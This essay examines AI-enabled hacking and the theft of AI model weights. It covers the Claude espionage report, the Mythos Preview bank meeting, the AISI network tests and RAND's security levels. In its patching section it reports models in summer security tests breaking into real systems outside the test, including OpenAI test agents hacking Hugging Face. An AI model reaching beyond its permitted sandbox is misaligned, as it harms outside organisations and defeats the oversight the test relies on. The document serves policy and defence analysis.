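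The NCSC called for urgent action after the American warning but kept to its existing timetable. Its chief executive, Richard Horne, told organisations with sensitive data, critical systems or complex technology to speed up, as Otto reports. He advised most others to take a "measured approach" and improve their general security. A hospital that holds genetic records would be in the first group, while a bakery that keeps only this week's orders would need little more than up-to-date software.

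## Preparing for AI-enabled attacks and for the theft of AI models

Hacking by AI was observed less than two years after it was forecast, so it offers some evidence of what makes leaders act. AI companies also have to decide how well to protect their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. A thief who copied them could run the model without its maker's safeguards. No government is publicly known to have stolen the weights of a leading model.

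### From forecast to incident

In early 2025, a sceptic could fairly describe most warnings about AI and hacking as guesses. *AI and Cyber*, a commentary by Tom Johansmeyer for the British defence research institute RUSI, compared them with decades of exaggerated warnings about cyber war, such as those of a "cyber Pearl Harbor". Johansmeyer noted how often forecasters wrote "could" and "may", and feared that their warnings would draw attention and money away from real problems such as Russian aggression and natural disasters.

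Looking for conditional verbs is a poor test of a warning, because any honest warning about something that has not happened must use them. Johansmeyer's other suggestion, that officials examine specific scenarios and their effects, is more useful. Boards also need to examine these to tell a credible mechanism from a vague fear.

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work and that people made only a few decisions in each attack. Claude also made up information, such as passwords that did not work.

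Anthropic's disclosure gave boards limited evidence. It did not name the victims, so directors could not tell whether any company like theirs was among them. Outside researchers complained that it had too little technical detail for anyone to check. But the disclosure led a committee of the US House of Representatives to ask Anthropic's chief executive to testify.

### The bank meeting of 7 April 2026

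On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it declined to release to the public. In the company's tests, the model found and exploited weaknesses in every major operating system and web browser, including a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. RTÉ's *Bessent, Powell warned bank CEOs about Anthropic model risks* reports that about 40 technology companies would get access. Anthropic wanted them to repair important software before anyone else had a similar model.

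The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell met in Washington with the heads of five of the largest US banks. According to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026), they called the meeting at short notice to make sure banks knew about the risk and were taking precautions. Many of the chief executives were already in the city for another event. JPMorgan's Jamie Dimon could not attend, but his bank was among those with access to the model.

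None of the examples Anthropic had published specifically involved a bank, so the chief executives were hearing about a demonstration rather than an attack on a company like theirs. But they heard about it directly from their regulators, while a CISO's warning usually has to go through committees and budget papers first.

Ovais Rehman Shah, a graduate student at Cornell Law School, writes in Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings* that the meeting produced no rules or written record but may still have legal consequences. Directors of companies incorporated in Delaware can be personally liable if they persistently ignore a warning about a central risk. No court has decided whether a private warning from the Treasury secretary counts as such a warning.

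If one of these banks suffers a serious attack, lawyers may have only people's memories to show what its chief executive heard. Shah suggests that officials should send a confidential summary after such a meeting, and that each bank should give it to the board's risk committee and record its response. That record would also guard against outcome bias.

In a June letter from the Senate Banking Committee (2026), Senator Elizabeth Warren complained that Bessent had "merely convened a meeting" while regulators planned to restrict what bank examiners could do about poor security. Under the proposed rule, examiners could act only if serious harm to a bank's finances was "likely", not if it was "possible" or "plausible". Warren opposes the administration's bank policy in general, but her objection is strong for speculative threats, because examiners can hardly show that an attack is likely if nothing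 similar has ever happened.

The banks declined to comment. The meeting shows that a demonstration can quickly bring regulators and chief executives together, but there is no evidence yet that it made the banks spend more.

### The rush to repair software

In June the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, warned that AI would transform both hacking and defence within months. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by September, software makers had been issuing patches at record rates. The warning may not have been the cause, because AI was also finding many more flaws to fix. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre as saying that the Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand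 flaws in a month. The kernel is the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

A patch can break software that was working. The Associated Press reported that Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the NSA all had outages between 11 and 17 November. The director of national intelligence attributed the NSA's outage to patching flaws that AI had found. The government and the companies said there was no evidence that the outages were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, and Microsoft said its outage did not stem from AI. The link between hurried patching and the outages therefore rests on the director's explanation of the NSA outage.

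A company that tests a patch before installing it remains exposed to attack during the testing. Suppose an untested patch has a 1 in 200 chance of stopping the business for a day, at a cost of £2 million, and ten days of testing would reveal the fault. Testing then saves an expected £10,000. If an attack through the unpatched flaw would cost £20 million, testing is worthwhile only if the chance of an attack in those ten days is below 1 in 2,000. If AI helps attackers exploit new flaws sooner, testing will be worthwhile for fewer patches.

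Installing every patch at once becomes risky when there are many. A company that installed 300 untested patches with those odds would have about a 78 per cent chance of at least one outage. It could reduce both dangers by immediately patching the systems that attackers can reach from the internet and testing the patches for other systems before installing them.

Attempts to measure the danger also caused harm. During security tests over the summer, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems outside the test. Martin reports that most got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. In one case, AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models (CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* (2026)).

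### The attacks of autumn 2026 and the December test

On 3 November, experts had still not seen a rise in exploited flaws to match the rise in discovered ones. Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had observed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Both statements could be accurate, because the attackers were using familiar weaknesses rather than newly discovered ones. But the agency may also have taken two months to recognise the increase. A company with a wait-and-see strategy should add a similar delay to its own lead time.

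The NCSC stressed that AI had made attacks faster and cheaper but had not given attackers new abilities. Johansmeyer's advice to concentrate on tangible threats therefore still had some value. A company that had spent 2025 fixing old software and weak passwords was probably better prepared than one that had bought an elaborate defence against AI-enabled attacks.

A demonstration in December was more worrying. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had built a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in (AISI, *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra*, 2026). The results below are from Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

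| OpenAI model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI had spent five months on the network and expected it to withstand attacks for much longer. No model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until Mythos Preview did in April.

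The test was easier than a real attack in some ways. Nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access. AISI had also switched off the safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with the models. Twelve successes out of 12 are strong evidence about this network but weaker evidence about other companies' networks.

An earlier outside test, Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, was more reassuring. It found that the model could do serious damage but did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two tests used different targets, so both results may be right, but a board that had read only Irregular's might have concluded that a well-defended company was safe.

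The NCSC said in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that AI's progress "changes the risk calculus for all organisations". A month earlier, in *Cyber chief* (2026), it had forecast AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

| When | What leaders learned | Visible response |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | An incident: Anthropic's report of the espionage campaign | A congressional committee asked for testimony |
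| April 2026 | A demonstration, followed by a summons | Five bank chiefs attended, and the Bank of Canada held its own meeting |
| June 2026 | A forecast from the Five Eyes | Patching reached record rates, perhaps for other reasons |
| December 2026 | A demonstration by AISI | The NCSC called on all organisations to act |

Most of these responses came from officials and software makers. There is much less evidence about ordinary boards, since the 2026 board surveys mainly record what leaders worry about. Researchers could compare the five banks' actions after April with those of similar banks that were not at the meeting. The difference might be small, because the other banks could read about the meeting three days later.

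### RAND's five security levels

AISI had permission to remove the models' safeguards, but a thief with the weights would not need permission. In *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish (2024) reports that his research group removed the safety training from Llama 2, a freely available model, for a few hundred dollars.

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), the American research organisation RAND proposed five levels of protection, each defined by the attacker that a company at that level should be able to withstand.

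| Level | Attacker | Example of the protection required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | Basic measures that most companies already have |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | All copies of the weights sit on a few monitored systems |
| 3 | Criminal gangs and disloyal employees | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | Hardware limits how fast data can leave |
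| 5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Weights not in public use sit on a completely isolated network |

The size of a model's weights helps defenders. A leading model takes up terabytes, and if hardware limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second, copying a single terabyte would take more than 11 days. But a thief could instead bribe an employee or break into the building, and RAND warns that extra protection against one route does not make up for a gap in another.

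The levels are based on the judgement of about 30 experts, not on trials. The experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2, but some thought that level 3 measures would stop anybody, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. Attackers also improve, so if AI gives criminal gangs skills that only governments used to have, a company will need stronger measures just to stay at level 3.

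Whether the theft of model weights is unprecedented depends on what it is compared with, because thefts of valuable technical secrets have a long record even if thefts of weights do not. RAND counted at least one leading model, and arguably two, that had leaked irreversibly, though neither leak was a state break-in. Ladish points out that China stole designs for the F-35 fighter aircraft, which the US government had every reason to protect.

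### Where the companies stand

Outside estimates of AI companies' security have changed little in almost three years. In February 2024 Ladish, who had worked on security at Anthropic, guessed that most leading AI companies were between levels 2 and 3. In May 2025 Thiergart (2025) estimated in *Security* that most were finishing level 2 and moving to level 3. In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic at or below level 3, according to Mehta (2026) in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*.

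Anthropic disputes the newspaper's description of the assessments and says RAND made them without seeing its internal systems (Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). But in its risk report that August, Anthropic described sophisticated insiders and state attackers with previously unknown methods as "out of scope" for its current safeguards, and added that no leading developer could meet that standard. The companies may still have made progress that does not show up on such a coarse scale.

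In September, researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI's systems with the help of Anthropic's Claude, as CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports. The attempt was part of a bug-hunting programme (Rao (2026), in *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT*). It showed that an opponent much weaker than a government could get into OpenAI's systems. It does not show that the researchers could have stolen a model, because copying a company's weights is harder than entering its systems.

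### What the highest level would take

RAND judged in 2024 that no company could yet reach security level 5, partly because some of the equipment did not exist. Ladish understood from RAND's interim report that the research might take five years, and guessed that the whole effort would cost about a third of an AI company's budget. He admitted that this was not a careful estimate. Nevo estimates in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that full-scale secure data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, and he wants the US government to lead the work.

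*SL5 Standard for AI Security*, a draft standard published in 2026, first covers the work that takes longest, such as constructing buildings, buying hardware and developing skills. It argues that companies must start now if they want to be able to reach level 5 by 2028 or 2029, because this work cannot be done at short notice. Thiergart co-leads a task force that wants companies to be able to switch on level 5 within three to six months of deciding to, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

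Under this plan, a company would treat security as a real option, paying early for whatever has a long lead time and postponing the measures that most disrupt its work, such as cutting off staff access to the model weights. The cost estimates call for caution because they come from people who want the work done. Nevo led RAND's study, and Thiergart's task force exists to make security level 5 possible.

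Sceptics can also question how long the protection would stay valuable. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 the computing power needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, two years from now a competitor could match today's model with an eighth of the computing power. Competitors can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. US agencies say Chinese companies are doing this systematically (Townsend, 2026, *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities*).

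Neither method requires the weights, so even protecting them perfectly would not keep a model's abilities exclusive for long. It would still prevent a thief from using the newest model immediately. Theft may do the most damage then, because defenders have had little time to fix the flaws the model could find.

### Why a company may gain little by paying alone

A company whose model weights are stolen bears only part of the harm, so it has less incentive to protect them. The same externality problem already weakens ordinary security spending. Nevo adds that companies are in a race, and one that spends heavily on security falls behind if the others do not. Brianna Rosen, a former White House security official whom Mehta quotes, says that better protection would require isolated systems and tighter limits on what employees can see. Such measures could slow the development of new models, which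 would hurt a company's competitiveness beyond the money spent.

A government that wants to steal an advanced model can also target whichever company is easiest to steal from. Suppose five companies have similar models and each has a 50 per cent chance of having its weights stolen, independently of the others. The chance of at least one theft is about 97 per cent. If one company makes theft impossible, that chance falls only to 94 per cent, but if all five cut their own risk to 10 per cent, it falls to 41 per cent.

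If only one company pays to secure its model weights, it protects its own property but does little to keep the technology from a thief, who can steal a competitor's weights instead. This argument against paying alone is weaker for a company with a clear lead, because no competitor's weights would be a good substitute for its own.

A legal requirement would remove the disadvantage among the companies it covered, but not against foreign competitors. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, says AI companies should have to do more. Thiergart suggests rewards instead, such as cheaper electricity or exemptions from building rules for companies that reach a given level of security. Nevo proposes that the government own the most secure data centres, which would move much of the cost to taxpayers.

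### Stronger safeguards before proof

In 2023 Anthropic published a policy that ties a model's safeguards to what the model can do. In May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under the policy's third level of protection, although it had not established that the model required that level. Anthropic could not rule out that the model might help someone with basic technical knowledge make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. It had been able to rule this out for earlier models.

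The protections included filters on dangerous requests and more than 100 security controls, some of which limited how fast data could leave the systems that held the weights. Anthropic said it could relax the protections if further tests showed they were unnecessary. If it had waited for certainty and the danger had been real, it could not have taken back what users had already learned.

Anthropic had made its precaution somewhat easier to adopt. About a week earlier, it had changed the policy so that this level no longer had to protect against employees who had, or could request, access to systems that process the weights. RAND's level 3 is meant to stop such insiders.

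Anthropic's "cannot rule it out" argument rested on more than mere possibility, because the company had a specific harm in mind and its test results were getting worse. The safeguards were also limited enough that the company could still release the model.

OpenAI has used similar reasoning. In July 2025 it applied its stronger biological safeguards to a new agent without definitive evidence that the agent was dangerous. Before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the model had reached "Critical" hacking ability, the highest level in its framework. It later launched GPT-6.2 Astra with a "Critical" rating, which AISI's results supported.

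Companies have also made their commitments more flexible. In April 2025 OpenAI allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to stop training more capable models whenever its safeguards were not ready. Its new policy separates what Anthropic will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and commits it to regular risk reports like the one in August.

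Early commitments to protect model weights were modest. Nevo found that Google DeepMind planned only level 2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI promised no specific security measures for comparable dangers. Google DeepMind extended its framework in September 2025 to cover harmful manipulation, a different problem from theft.

These changes fit the argument about the disadvantage of acting alone. A company that keeps a promise to stop falls behind if its competitors continue, and withdrawing a promise it could not keep may be more honest. But outsiders then have less reason to expect the company to act when its own tests show danger.

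### The evidence dilemma

In January 2025, the *International AI Safety Report* called this problem the "evidence dilemma," which arises because AI can improve faster than researchers can gather evidence about its risks. About 100 experts wrote the report under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, with the support of 30 countries. Leaders who act on limited evidence may choose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary, but waiting for better evidence may leave them unprepared when a serious danger arrives.

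The case for acting early is strongest when the harm is permanent and the protection takes a long time to build. A company cannot recall copied weights, and a secure data centre takes more than a few months to construct. Evidence of a threat can also appear suddenly. Only about eight months passed between the first success on AISI's small test network and the first on its hardest one. The American federal agency whose security purchases took three years to get through the budget could not have responded in that time.

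The case for waiting is that early measures may be the wrong ones. RAND expected its advice on AI-specific protections to change rapidly within a few years. A company that built its data centres around today's advice might have to rebuild them, and a legal requirement could force every company to make the same mistake. People who sell or promote protection also benefit when others believe there is no time to check.

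Most companies can avoid much of this dilemma when they prepare for AI-enabled attacks, because patches, stronger passwords and offline backups are useful even if attackers don't use AI. The dilemma is harder for AI companies, because much of level 5 would be hard to justify without the threat of a government stealing their models.

The *International AI Safety Report* describes a partial solution, in which developers agree in advance on the evidence that will trigger stronger measures. A trigger works only if the company can finish its response before the danger arrives. A dangerous test result might leave time to restrict who can use the weights, but not to design and construct a new building. A company that relies on triggers therefore has to start construction before any of them is met.
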